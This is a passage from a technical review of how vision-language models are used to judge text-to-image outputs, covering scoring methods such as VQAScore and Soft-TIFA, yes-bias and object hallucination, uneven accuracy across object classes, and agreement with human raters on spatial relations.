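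Lin and colleagues compared VQAScore with the splitting methods using the same judge, CLIP-FlanT5. On the full Winoground benchmark, VQAScore matched both images and both captions correctly 46.0% of the time, compared with 16.0% for TIFA and 9.8% for DSG. Random scores would succeed 16.7% of the time, and people succeeded 85.5% of the time. DSG probably fell below chance because counting "yes" answers often gives two captions the same score, and a tie earns no credit. On pairs of images generated from the TIFA prompts, VQAScore ranked the two images as people did 71.2% of the time, compared with 54.1% for CLIPScore.

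#### The GenEval 2 comparison

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues compared the methods on GenEval 2 prompts, using pictures from eight generators. People checked every element, and a picture counted as correct only if all its elements were right. Kamath and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each method's scores agreed with these judgments. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen correct picture higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%.

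| Judge model | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 91.6% | 92.4% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.0% | 88.1% | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 89.8% | 87.0% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 90.6% |

With Qwen3-VL as the judge, the geometric mean gave the wrong picture the higher score in about one pair in 18. It did better than the arithmetic mean partly because people counted a picture as wrong if any element was wrong, and the geometric mean drops sharply when one element is wrong.

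The best method also depends on the judge model. VQAScore did better than Soft-TIFA when GPT-4o was the judge, but *LogicVal* (2026) uses Soft-TIFA with GPT-4o. With the Qwen judges, VQAScore agreed less well with people on pictures from generators newer than the judge. Soft-TIFA was less affected. This problem is a form of the benchmark drift that affected the original, detector-based GenEval.

An AUROC of 94.5% does not mean that the judge gets 94.5% of spatial relations right. The comparison mixes prompts of very different difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew 58% of three-element prompts correctly but only 4% of ten-element prompts. A judge that couldn't tell left from right could still order many pairs correctly by giving lower scores to images from long prompts or by noticing wrong counts. For the mug and its mirror image, a judge that couldn't detect arrangement would have an AUROC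 of 50%.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a method can do well on it and still score everything too high. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had an average geometric mean of 44.6%, but people judged that it drew the same prompts correctly 31.0% of the time.

#### Free-form prompts and graded ratings

More recent results favour VQAScore on prompts that people wrote. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods on GenAI-Bench, using Qwen3.5-27B as the judge for all of them. GenAI-Bench has 1,600 prompts from graphic designers, with human ratings from 1 to 5. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each method's scores with those ratings and with the ratings for TIFA's 160 prompts.

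| Method | GenAI-Bench, all prompts | GenAI-Bench, spatial prompts | TIFA's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| DEPICT | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

These results are compatible with those from GenEval 2 because the methods differed. Ramos and colleagues used only the arithmetic mean, with questions written by a language model. They measured agreement with graded ratings, while Kamath and colleagues counted each picture as either right or wrong. VQAScore looks like the better choice for everyday prompts about position, and it needs only one question. The evidence for the geometric mean is stronger when prompts are templated and every element must be right.

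DEPICT averages VQAScore with a score from element questions. The average agreed with people better than either score alone, both on GenAI-Bench as a whole and on TIFA's prompts. The choice of judge model can matter as much as the formula. VQAScore reached 75.5% on Winoground with Qwen3.5-27B, up from 46.0% with CLIP-FlanT5.

### Where errors enter

A score can go wrong at four points: writing the questions, recognising the objects, judging the relation and combining the answers.

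A question can't help score an image if its answer is the same for a right and a wrong picture. For the Winoground caption "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", DSG generated a question about whether there was another person, and the answer is yes whichever person is angry. Ramos and colleagues found that splitting captions in DSG's way gave identical questions for 13% of Winoground's caption pairs. For those pairs, even a perfect judge would have to give both captions the same score. When the language model generated questions directly from the full caption, the questions were identical for 0.5% of pairs.

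The expected answer can be wrong as well. For "a kitchen with no people", a language model may write "Are there people?", while DSG and Soft-TIFA (as Ramos and colleagues ran it) still expect "yes". On a test with many such captions, where guessing would score 25%, Soft-TIFA scored 19%. DEPICT has the VLM answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone. If the probabilities of "yes" are p and c, its score for the question is roughly

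pc + (1 − p)(1 − c),

which is high when both answers are "yes" or both are "no". This part of DEPICT scored 88% on the same test. It wouldn't rescue the mug-and-knife example, because the prompt makes c close to 1 and the score then depends almost entirely on p.

Suppose the generator draws everything correctly but the judge fails to recognise the knife. A method that counts answers separately takes off one mark out of three. DSG takes off two, because it also skips the relation question. If the judge mistakes a spoon for a knife, it can approve the position of a knife that isn't there.

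A bias toward answering "yes" is most harmful when a question asks about a spatial relation, because the generator often draws both objects but puts them in the wrong places. Lin and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of DSG's Winoground questions whose correct answer was "no". Scoring an image by the probability of "yes", rather than by the answer itself, can reduce the problem if that probability is lower for wrong images than for right ones.

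**Combining the answers.** An arithmetic mean gives each relation less weight as prompts get longer. If a picture has seven elements and only the relation is wrong, a perfect judge still gives it 0.86. With a geometric mean, one mistaken answer can sharply lower the score. If a judge gives 0.99 to six correct elements and mistakenly gives 0.001 to the seventh, a perfect picture scores 0.37. The chance of at least one mistake also rises with the number of questions. A judge that answers each question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all three mug-and-knife questions right 86% of the time, but all ten questions about a long prompt only 60% of the time.

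VQAScore doesn't require writing questions or combining answers, so it avoids the errors specific to those steps. But a low VQAScore doesn't show whether the judge failed to find the knife or found it on the wrong side of the mug.

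## Recognising the objects: why accuracy differs between object classes

A VLM can't check whether a mug is to the left of a knife if it doesn't recognise the knife. VLMs are much better at recognising objects than at judging relations, but their recognition accuracy varies widely between object classes, which average scores don't show.

### An attempt to build an automatic judge

In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chang and colleagues trained small generators on What'sUp photographs and needed an automatic check that each picture had the right objects on the right sides. The pictures were only 64 pixels wide and 32 high. CLIPScore was correct only 37% of the time, and the two VLMs they tried, LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2 (a successor to BLIP), were close to chance at choosing the right relation.

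So the researchers asked about the objects instead of the relation. They cut each picture down the middle into two squares, with one object in each. They then asked 18 questions about each square, one for each object class in What'sUp, such as "Is a mug in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other 17. The relation follows from which object is in which square.

| Questions | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 |
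|---|---|---|
| Object present, correct answer "yes" | 100% | 83.6% |
| Object absent, correct answer "no" | 12.1% | 94.2% |
| All questions | 16.9% | 93.6% |

BLIP-2 answered "yes" to 88% of the questions about absent objects, which made it useless as a judge. LLaVA-1.5 looked much better, but it was right about both squares in only 68% of pictures, and checking a generated picture requires getting both right. If its misses were independent, a model that recognises 83.6% of the objects present would recognise both in about 70% of pictures. Most of the loss may therefore come from LLaVA-1.5 failing to recognise objects that were present.

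A few classes caused much of the trouble.

| Classes left out | Pictures with both squares judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Tape, flower | 83% |
| Tape, flower, knife | 87% |
| Tape, flower, knife, fork, scissors | 92% |

The generators drew objects from 15 classes. If every pair of classes was equally common, about 26% of the pictures contained tape or a flower, and LLaVA-1.5 judged only about a quarter of those correctly. On the same assumption, leaving out the five worst classes removes 57% of the pictures, so the 92% applies to less than half of the pictures the judge was supposed to check.

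LLaVA-1.5 most often mistook a mug for a cup, which happened 68 times. It also mistook a can for a cap 36 times and a bowl for a plate 28 times. Chang and colleagues attribute the errors to similar meanings. That explanation fits mugs and bowls but not scissors, which the model mistook for a remote control, headphones or a cap 70 times in total. Tape, one of the two classes with the lowest accuracy, doesn't appear among the ten most common confusions. Either its errors were spread over many classes or the model often didn't recognise it as anything on the list.

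The researchers replaced the VLM with a small image classifier. They trained it further on single objects cropped from the original photographs, with an extra "blank" label for squares where the generator had drawn nothing. They checked 144 generated examples by hand, and the classifier was right on all of them. They treat it as an oracle, although 144 correct answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. It works because the task is narrow. The backgrounds are clean, the dividing line between the objects is always in the middle, and the classifier has to recognise only 15 objects. It can't judge prompts about any others.

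### What a "yes" is worth

LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy of 93.6% is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that answered "no" to every question would have scored 94.4%. Precision gives a better idea of what its "yes" verdicts are worth. If π is the share of questions for which the object is present (the base rate), r is recall and s is specificity, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)(1 − s)).

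With one true label and 17 false ones per square, LLaVA-1.5's precision is

0.836 / (0.836 + 17 × 0.058) = 46%.

More than half of the model's "yes" answers are wrong, because a 5.8% error rate produces about one wrong "yes" over 17 questions. For BLIP-2, only about 6% of "yes" answers are correct, or 1 / (1 + 17 × 0.879).

A VQA judge normally works under easier conditions, because its questions cover only the objects named in the prompt, and the generator has usually drawn them. If the object is present in 80% of pictures, LLaVA-1.5's precision rises to 98% with no change in the model. BLIP-2's rises to 82%, hardly better than the 80% that passing every picture would give.

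The base rate has the opposite effect on "no" verdicts. The table applies LLaVA-1.5's recall and specificity to four base rates.

| Object present in | "Yes" verdicts that are right | "No" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 18 cases | 46% | 99% |
| 50% | 94% | 85% |
| 80% | 98% | 59% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 5% |

The last row is close to the situation with current generators. In the human evaluation for GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues found that Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time. At that rate, a judge with LLaVA-1.5's error rates would reject about 17 properly drawn objects for every missing one it caught. If the judge follows DSG's rule, each false rejection also cancels the question about the relation. So with a good generator, the main concern for object questions is the judge's recall, which differed widely between object classes for LLaVA-1.5.

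Newer models also have error rates of this size. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) uses a judge based on an object detector, with thresholds set using 240 hand-labelled pictures. The judge passes 84% of correct pictures and rejects 96% of wrong ones. If a generator got 90% of its pictures right, 99% of the pictures this judge passed would be correct, but so would about 60% of the pictures it rejected.

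### Yes-bias in questions about objects

Object hallucination means reporting that an absent object is present. The usual test for it is POPE, which has six questions about each of 500 COCO photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that aren't. The absent objects are either random classes, the most common classes in the collection, or the classes that most often appear with the objects in the photograph.

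*CAST* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" to 197 of 1,500 questions about randomly chosen absent objects, and to 274 of 1,500 about common ones. It cites earlier work that attributes such errors to the instructions used to fine-tune these models, which mostly describe things that are in the picture and so give few examples of answering "no".

CAST steers the model's attention towards the image. On the common classes, it cut the number of false "yes" answers from 274 to 120, but the number of present objects that the model denied rose from 140 to 223. Accuracy rose from 86% to 89% on POPE, where half the objects are absent. If the model were judging a generator that draws 99% of the requested objects, the same error rates would lower its accuracy from 91% to 85%. Reducing yes-bias can therefore make a model worse at judging generated images even when its POPE score improves.

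False "yes" answers are more common when the missing object would fit the scene. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 models on POPE and on a version with corrected labels. With the original labels, one 26-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5 answered "yes" for 7% of absent objects chosen at random, but for 34% of those that often appear with the objects in the photograph. A model checking a generated picture of a place setting may therefore report a knife when there is only a fork.

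Researchers disagree about where in the model this bias arises. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) trained linear probes on a VLM's internal activations. The probes detected whether an object was present with over 95% accuracy, even when the researchers had masked the object out of a photograph. But the model's output layer gave higher scores to absent objects that usually occur with the visible ones, such as a television or a laptop. This suggests that the model has the right information internally and the output layer overrides it.

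*SHIELD* (2025) points to the vision encoder instead. It gave a VLM pictures of pure noise and asked about each of several classes ten times.

| Class | "Yes" answers to noise images |
|---|---|
| Person | 100% |
| Skis | 80% |
| Snowboard, bird | 30% |
| Backpack, skateboard, bowl | 20% |
| Knife, scissors, keyboard, carrot | 10% |
| Sink | 0% |

When noise replaced the encoder's output as input to the language model, no class got more than 20%. This suggests that the encoder produces something person-like even from noise. With ten questions per class, the differences between 10% and 30% mean little, but those for "person" and "skis" are too large to be due to chance. The two explanations are compatible, since an encoder could favour some classes and an output layer could add a preference for familiar combinations.

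The bias also appears with generated pictures. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) compared several judges' answers with human answers to 1,810 yes-or-no questions about 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3. The weaker judges leaned towards "yes". Asking all the questions at once or one at a time made almost no difference.

### Why some classes are harder than others

#### Rare classes

Models recognise a class less accurately when they have seen few examples of it. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counted how often the concepts from 27 test datasets occur in the captions and images of pretraining data, and found that models perform better on the more frequent concepts. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found a similar effect for emotions in two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, whose accuracy on an emotion was correlated with how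 often its name appears in books.

Rarity also produces false "yes" answers. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched a collection of web images for pictures that made a VLM say an absent object was present. It covered 380 classes and used an object detector to exclude pictures that might contain the object. When people checked ten results per class for one of the models, 5.2% of the pictures contained the object and 7.8% were unclear. The search found an average of 506 misleading pictures per object for the rarest classes, and fewer as classes became more common.

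The training text may explain some of these errors. One model detected a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of bare mountainsides. Several American peaks and ridges are named Ptarmigan, so the model may have learned from captions to associate the word with mountains.

Methods for detecting hallucinations are also biased against rare object classes. *CLOSE* (2026) combines four signals to detect objects hallucinated by a VLM. On AMBER, a test with several hundred classes, rare classes made up 5% to 8% of the objects mentioned, but 29% to 50% of those that one signal ranked as most suspicious. More than half of these rare objects were actually in the image. Combining that signal with the other three reduced the rare classes' share of the most suspicious objects to between 13% and 23%.

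#### Near-synonyms

A mug is arguably a kind of cup, so a model that answers "yes" to both labels for the same object hasn't clearly made a mistake. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had to treat "notebook computer" and "laptop" as the same class to score models fairly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 10% to 15% lower when the wrong answers were classes easily confused with the right one than when they were chosen at random.

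Such confusions affect a judge's verdict only if the generator makes the same substitution. Chang and colleagues asked about all 18 classes, so every mug that LLaVA-1.5 labelled a cup counted as an error. A judge asked only "Is there a mug?" will be misled only if the generator draws a cup instead.

Recognition also depends on which name is used for an object. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a method that finds the synonyms of a class name, counts them in the pretraining text and uses the most frequent one. Replacing "cash machine" with "ATM" improved recognition without retraining. The same change would be easy to make to a judge's questions, as long as the new word means the same thing.

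#### Small and thin objects, and low resolution

Three of LLaVA-1.5's five worst classes were knives, forks and scissors, which are all thin. In a square 32 pixels wide, a blade a tenth as wide is about three pixels across. People also have trouble with barely visible objects. Neuhaus and Hein found that COCO's annotators had missed people in the background and a sliver of carrot in a bowl of coleslaw. Augustin and colleagues' checkers sometimes couldn't tell a barn from a house in a low-resolution aerial picture.

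But low resolution can't fully explain the results of Chang and colleagues, because the same small squares contained enough information for their trained classifier to tell 15 known classes apart. LLaVA-1.5 was probably trained on few pictures that small, and it wasn't trained on these particular objects photographed in this way. A typical generated picture today, at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, has 512 times as many pixels as one of theirs, so low resolution should matter much less now, except for small objects in the background.

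#### Unusual styles and viewpoints

Generated pictures can differ from the photographs that a judge learned from. The clearest cases involve object detectors trained on a fixed set of classes. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) shows such a detector failing on artistic styles that are rare in its training data. Kamath and colleagues note that COCO usually shows dining tables from above, with people or chairs around them. A detector trained on COCO missed the dining table in a picture generated by Bagel, a 2025 model. VLMs learn from a wider range of pictures, so they are probably less sensitive to style, but neither study measures this class by class.

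### Whether the gap has narrowed

The best models have become much better at recognising common objects in ordinary photographs. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly identified 18% of the common absent objects in POPE as present, while Ovis2-8B, a newer open model, did so for 5%. Newer models aren't always better, however. The figure for the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 mentioned above was 21%.

Errors in POPE's labels make recall harder to compare. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of its "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were debatable, often because the picture showed something similar, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore have been marked wrong on at least 9.3% of the questions labelled "yes". With corrected labels, the smaller Ovis2-4B recognised 95.3% of present objects and rejected 94.6% of absent ones. The InternVL2.5 model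 recognised 99.8% but rejected only 79.4%. Either could be the better judge of generated images, depending on how often the generator leaves out an object.

Accuracy drops sharply on harder pictures. Augustin and colleagues made a test called DASH-B from 1,341 pictures in which two other VLMs had wrongly detected one of 70 objects when it was absent. The table gives the share of absent objects that each model correctly rejected.

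| Model | POPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 97.3% | 40.9% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.1% |

GPT-4o-mini did best on DASH-B, at 76.7%. The researchers selected these pictures for being misleading, so the scores don't measure how often a judge would go wrong on ordinary ones. They do show that a score of 95% on 80 common classes is weak evidence of accuracy on the rest. Increasing a model's size alone didn't help much. The pictures found in the original search misled the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL 19% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter version 18%.

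The wording of the question had a larger effect on PaliGemma, which was trained on questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?". The researchers tested it on pictures that had fooled it when the question was "Can you see a … in this image?". It answered "yes" 72% of the time on average over 11 wordings, but 31% of the time when the wording was close to its training question.

Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 ImageNet photographs from 625 classes by hand and asked models to name the objects in them. GPT-4o scored 82.4%, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 76.7%, and the best classifier trained on ImageNet scored 90.0%. With the original labels, GPT-4o had scored 76.4% and the best classifier 90.1%, so bad labels explain part of the VLMs' apparent weakness. SigLIP 2 scored 87.1%, better than either generative model, although contrastive models like it do no better than chance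 at telling left from right.

These results don't show whether a current judge would still fail on tape. SHIELD's noise experiment is one of the few with published results for individual classes, and it doesn't use generated pictures. There seems to be no breakdown by class for a late-2026 judge on the output of current generators. The average gap between models and people has clearly narrowed for common objects. The results from DASH-B and CLOSE make it likely that models still do worse on rare classes, but we don't know by how much.

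### How uneven classes distort a comparison

If a generator draws an object in a share p of pictures, and the judge has recall r and wrongly affirms a share f of absent objects, the judge's score for that class is

score = f + p(r − f).

As an invented example, suppose a judge recognises 95% of mugs and 60% of scissors, and for both classes wrongly reports the object in 5% of images that lack it. It assesses two generators on the same prompts, half asking for a mug and half for scissors.

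| Generator | Mugs drawn correctly | Scissors drawn correctly | True average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | 85.0% | 68.4% |
| B | 80% | 95% | 87.5% | 67.1% |

Generator B is better, but the judge ranks A first. The factor r − f is 0.90 for mugs and 0.55 for scissors, so an improvement in drawing scissors raises the score about 60% as much as an equal improvement in drawing mugs. If the judge had the same error rates for both classes, it would rank the generators correctly, though their scores would still be wrong.

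Uneven accuracy across object classes can distort comparisons between sets of prompts even more. If a generator draws mugs and scissors correctly 90% of the time each, this judge would give it 80% on a set with 80 prompts for mugs and 20 for scissors, but 61% with the proportions reversed. The second set would look much harder, even though the generator does equally well on both.

Marjit and colleagues scored 36 generators with their own VLM judge and found that prompts with people and animals were harder than prompts with food or vehicles. The generators may well be worse at people and animals, but a judge that was stricter or less accurate about those classes would produce the same pattern. Telling these explanations apart requires human labels for each class.

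The distortion can also look like a difference between spatial relations. If the judge recognises scissors less reliably than mugs, and most "behind" prompts in a test mention scissors while most "left of" prompts mention mugs, a generator will seem worse at "behind". Using every object equally often with every relation prevents this, although the judge's scores will still be too low for both relations.

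## Judging the relation: how often judges agree with people

A judge that has recognised the mug and the knife still has to decide which is on the left. For generated pictures, unlike test photographs, people have to supply the right answers, so researchers ask people and judges the same questions and compare their replies.

### Eight judges and 600 pictures

The most detailed comparison is in NegT2IBench, a benchmark by Elfatairy and colleagues. Its prompts state what a picture must show and what it must not. One may require a backpack above a parking meter, and another a backpack and a parking meter where the backpack is not above the meter. Each prompt contains one to four such statements about colour, material, direction, nearness, relative size or depth. Every object in the prompt has to appear, so a generator can't satisfy the second example by leaving out the backpack.

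Three people from a pool of 36 labelled each of 600 generated pictures, 100 from each category. They answered one yes-or-no question for each object and each statement, and the majority answer counted. A picture was correct only if every element was right, and 34.3% of the pictures met that standard.

Eight VLMs judged the same pictures. In one run they answered a single question about the whole prompt. In another they answered the same element questions as the people, and a picture passed only if every answer was correct. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the people's majority verdict.

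| Judge | One question about the whole prompt | Element questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.482 | 0.743 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.482 | 0.697 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.484 | 0.695 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.353 | 0.690 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.252 | 0.597 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.352 | 0.528 |
| VQAScore's model | 0.336 | 0.499 |
| mPLUG | 0.079 | 0.160 |

Element questions improved every judge, raising Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 73.5% to 88.5%. With a single question, four of the eight judges, including VQAScore's model, were less accurate than a judge that rejected every picture, which would have been right 65.7% of the time. Size made less difference than the form of the question, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with element questions did far better than the 32-billion-parameter version without them.

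Four of the judges exceeded the people's own kappa of 0.656. This doesn't make them more reliable than a person, because that figure comes from comparing each person with only two others, a noisier standard than the majority of three that the judges faced. (Their own scoring, which measures positions with an object detector instead of asking, reached 0.720.)

mPLUG, the best judge model in the original TIFA study, shows how badly a judge can age. With element questions, it passed only 8.8% of the pictures.

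Part of the gain from element questions could come from negation. Most of the prompts contain a negation, which the single question repeats, while the element questions ask about the backpack and the meter in the positive form and expect "no". But the gain also appears on prompts without negation, where element questions ranked the pictures more like people did than the single question did in 12 of 14 comparisons (seven judges, excluding mPLUG, at two prompt lengths). Each comparison used only 70 to 90 pictures, so the consistency across them is stronger evidence than any single result.

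### Relations compared with colours

Judges agree with people much more about colours than about relations. The table gives Kendall's tau between each judge's graded scores and the share of elements that people judged correct. The first column of figures covers seven judges, again without mPLUG.

| Category | Seven judges, one question | Qwen3-VL-32B, element questions | One person against two others |
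|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.65–0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Material | 0.45–0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Relative size | 0.25–0.53 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Depth | 0.34–0.45 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Direction | 0.29–0.49 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Nearness | 0.36–0.39 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

People disagree more about relations too. For "left of", "right of", "above" and "below", Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.617 for agreement with the majority and people scored 0.658. With 100 pictures per category, the margin of error is far larger than that difference. On depth, the judge also matches the majority about as closely as a person does. Much of the judge's apparent error on these relations may therefore come from pictures with no clear answer, such as a lamp up and to the left of a table.

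Relative size is different because people agreed well about which object was bigger or taller, but Qwen3-VL-32B was more than 20 points behind them. Even the best judge in this category, InternVL3.5-38B, reached only 0.617. This may be because a VLM relies on what it knows about the objects, so if a generator draws a cup larger than a bus, a judge may still answer that the bus is bigger. Elfatairy and colleagues did not test this explanation.

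The contrast between colours and relations has two causes besides the difficulty of the judgment. A prompt about relations names one more object than a prompt about colours with the same number of statements, which gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. The tau figures also cover every element in a picture, including the objects, so a judge can get a fair score on prompts about direction by detecting which objects are missing.

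An older study, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025), shows how large this second effect can be. It compared 12 scoring methods with human ratings of 2,400 pictures from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives Spearman correlations for five of the methods.

| Method | Colour | Two-dimensional positions | Three-dimensional positions |
|---|---|---|---|
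| VQAScore | 0.678 | 0.533 | 0.339 |
| DSG | 0.599 | 0.328 | 0.427 |
| TIFA | 0.684 | 0.311 | 0.195 |
| DA Score | 0.772 | 0.318 | 0.297 |
| CLIPScore | 0.282 | 0.369 | 0.315 |

The best correlation with human judgments was 0.772 for colour, 0.533 for two-dimensional positions and 0.427 for three-dimensional ones. CLIPScore, which can't distinguish left from right, did better on two-dimensional positions than TIFA and DSG, which include questions about them. DA Score uses only questions about objects and their attributes, yet its correlation was within 0.01 of DSG's. Most of these correlations must therefore come from something other than the relation, most likely from whether both objects appear, since early generators often left one out.

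NegT2IBench has the same weakness to a smaller degree, since CLIPScore reached a tau of 0.211 on its direction prompts. A correlation measured on "spatial prompts" therefore overstates how well a judge assesses the relation itself.

Kasaei and colleagues also found that the scores of question-based methods cluster near the maximum, so pictures that people rate differently get almost the same score.

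### What judges wrongly accept

Agreement figures don't show the direction of a judge's errors. Elfatairy and colleagues report each judge's results on affirmative items, which are the questions about objects and positive statements combined. An item counts as violated when people say the object is missing or the statement is false.

| Judge | Violated items accepted | Satisfied items rejected |
|---|---|---|
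| Qwen3-VL-32B | 19% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24% | 4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33% | 3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 39% | 3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40% | 3% |
| VQAScore's model | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 24% |
| mPLUG | 41% | 61% |

Six of the eight judges have a clear bias towards answering yes. VQAScore's model accepts about half of the violated items, so its specificity is close to chance. The six reject satisfied items at nearly the same rate, so they differ in quality almost entirely in how often they reject violated ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the opposite bias and rejects about a quarter of the satisfied items. Researchers who assume that every VLM judge is too lenient would misread its scores.

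These figures describe relations only indirectly, because the objects outnumber the positive statements by at least about two to one. If missing objects are easier to notice than wrong positions, judges accept a larger share of wrong positions than the table suggests. Elfatairy and colleagues don't publish separate figures for missing objects and wrong positions.

Researchers had noticed the yes-bias earlier. *What makes a good metric?* (2024) says a method's score should, at a minimum, respond to both the picture and the prompt and not depend on known shortcuts. The paper examined four recent methods and found that none had all the properties it recommends. Later work cites it as evidence that methods based on generated questions lean towards "yes".

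With element questions, Qwen3-VL-32B passed 33.5% of the 600 pictures, and people passed 34.3%. The model still disagreed with people on 69 pictures. It passed 32 that they rejected and rejected 37 that they passed, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the overall rate. People rejected about one in six of the pictures it passed, which matters to anyone who uses the judge to pick out individual pictures.

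### The wording of the question

In another run, Elfatairy and colleagues changed only the wording of the negated statements. They asked whether the backpack is not above the parking meter and expected "yes", instead of asking whether it is above the meter and expecting "no".

All eight judges, seven of which are in the table, agreed less with people after the change. A judge that understands the negation should reverse its answer every time, and the third column shows how often each judge did. The last two columns give the share of the 600 pictures that each judge passed with each wording. People passed 34.3%.

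| Judge | Change in kappa | Answers reversed | Passed, positive wording | Passed, negated wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.078 | 77.5% | 33.5% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.156 | 62.1% | 32.8% | 44.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.169 | 51.1% | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −0.188 | 58.9% | 36.2% | 41.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | −0.179 | 46.7% | 33.0% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.085 | 40.7% | 24.5% | 14.7% |
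| VQAScore's model | −0.013 | 80.0% | 32.7% | 35.3% |

InternVL3-8B gave the same answer to a statement and its negation more than half the time. It also tends to say "yes", so changing the wording to make "yes" the expected answer raised the share of pictures it passed by 14 points. The same change lowered the share passed by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which leans towards "no".

Wording still affects the scores when they come from a judge's probabilities instead of its answers. If a judge is consistent, its probabilities of "yes" for a statement and for its negation add up to 1. The sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.225 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 0.589 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

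Using a larger model didn't prevent this either, since InternVL3.5-38B lost almost as much agreement with people as the 8-billion-parameter version. VQAScore's model lost the least, but its agreement was already low.

A program that writes the questions can easily avoid this problem by putting every statement in the positive form and reversing the expected answer where the prompt contains a "not". The pictures for negated prompts are still harder to judge, however. Even with positive wording, Qwen3-VL-32B's kappa was 0.607 on negated statements, compared with 0.763 on affirmative ones. People also found the negated items harder, and all three gave the same answer to only 70.2% of them, compared with 88.3% of affirmative items.

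NegT2IBench tests only this one change of wording. Its prompts follow fixed templates in English, so it can't show whether "to the left of" and "on the left side of" get the same verdict. As described above, PaliGemma is sensitive to small changes in questions about objects, which suggests that any new judge is worth checking for such differences.

*FineGRAIN* (2025) avoids asking the VLM yes-or-no questions where it can. For the prompt "Three dogs", it asks the VLM how many dogs are in the picture. A language model then compares the reply with the prompt and returns a yes-or-no verdict, a score for ranking and an explanation. A bias towards "yes" can't determine the answer to "how many". The same approach would work for relations by asking where the mug is relative to the knife, but a model that favours one direction word, as LLaVA-1.6-Mistral seems to, would still make mistakes.

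### One question or several

Element questions have a large advantage in NegT2IBench, but that advantage doesn't hold everywhere. In *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, Chen, Ross and colleagues (2026) had five open VLMs score the 800 pictures from the TIFA study in two ways. In one, the VLM wrote multiple-choice questions from the prompt, filtered them and answered them from the picture. In the other, it answered VQAScore's single question about the whole prompt.

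Four of the five models agreed better with people when asked the single question, as measured by Spearman correlation. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best judge in both studies, reached 0.746 with the single question and 0.658 with its own questions. In NegT2IBench, the same model agreed better with people when it used its own questions.

Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal. In NegT2IBench, the judges received the same questions as the people, and the questions covered every requirement exactly. In the other study, the model wrote the questions and may have missed or repeated parts of the prompt. That method also counted right answers, which produces ties. VQAScore avoids these ties by using a probability.

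The human standards also differed. In NegT2IBench, a picture fails if any relation is wrong. The TIFA ratings cover how well the picture matches the prompt overall and give objects more weight than relations, so a judge that checks mainly the objects has only slightly lower agreement with them.

The evidence from NegT2IBench applies more directly to a prompt such as "a mug to the left of a knife", because the questions are easy to write and a wrong position should count as a failure.

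### Errors planted on purpose

Another way to test a judge is to damage a picture in a known way and see whether its score falls. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024) introduced an early version, T2IScoreScore. For each prompt, it has a set of pictures with more and more errors, arranged in a graph. It tests whether a scoring method orders them correctly and clearly separates pictures with different numbers of errors. People don't have to rate the pictures on a scale, because counting errors is enough.

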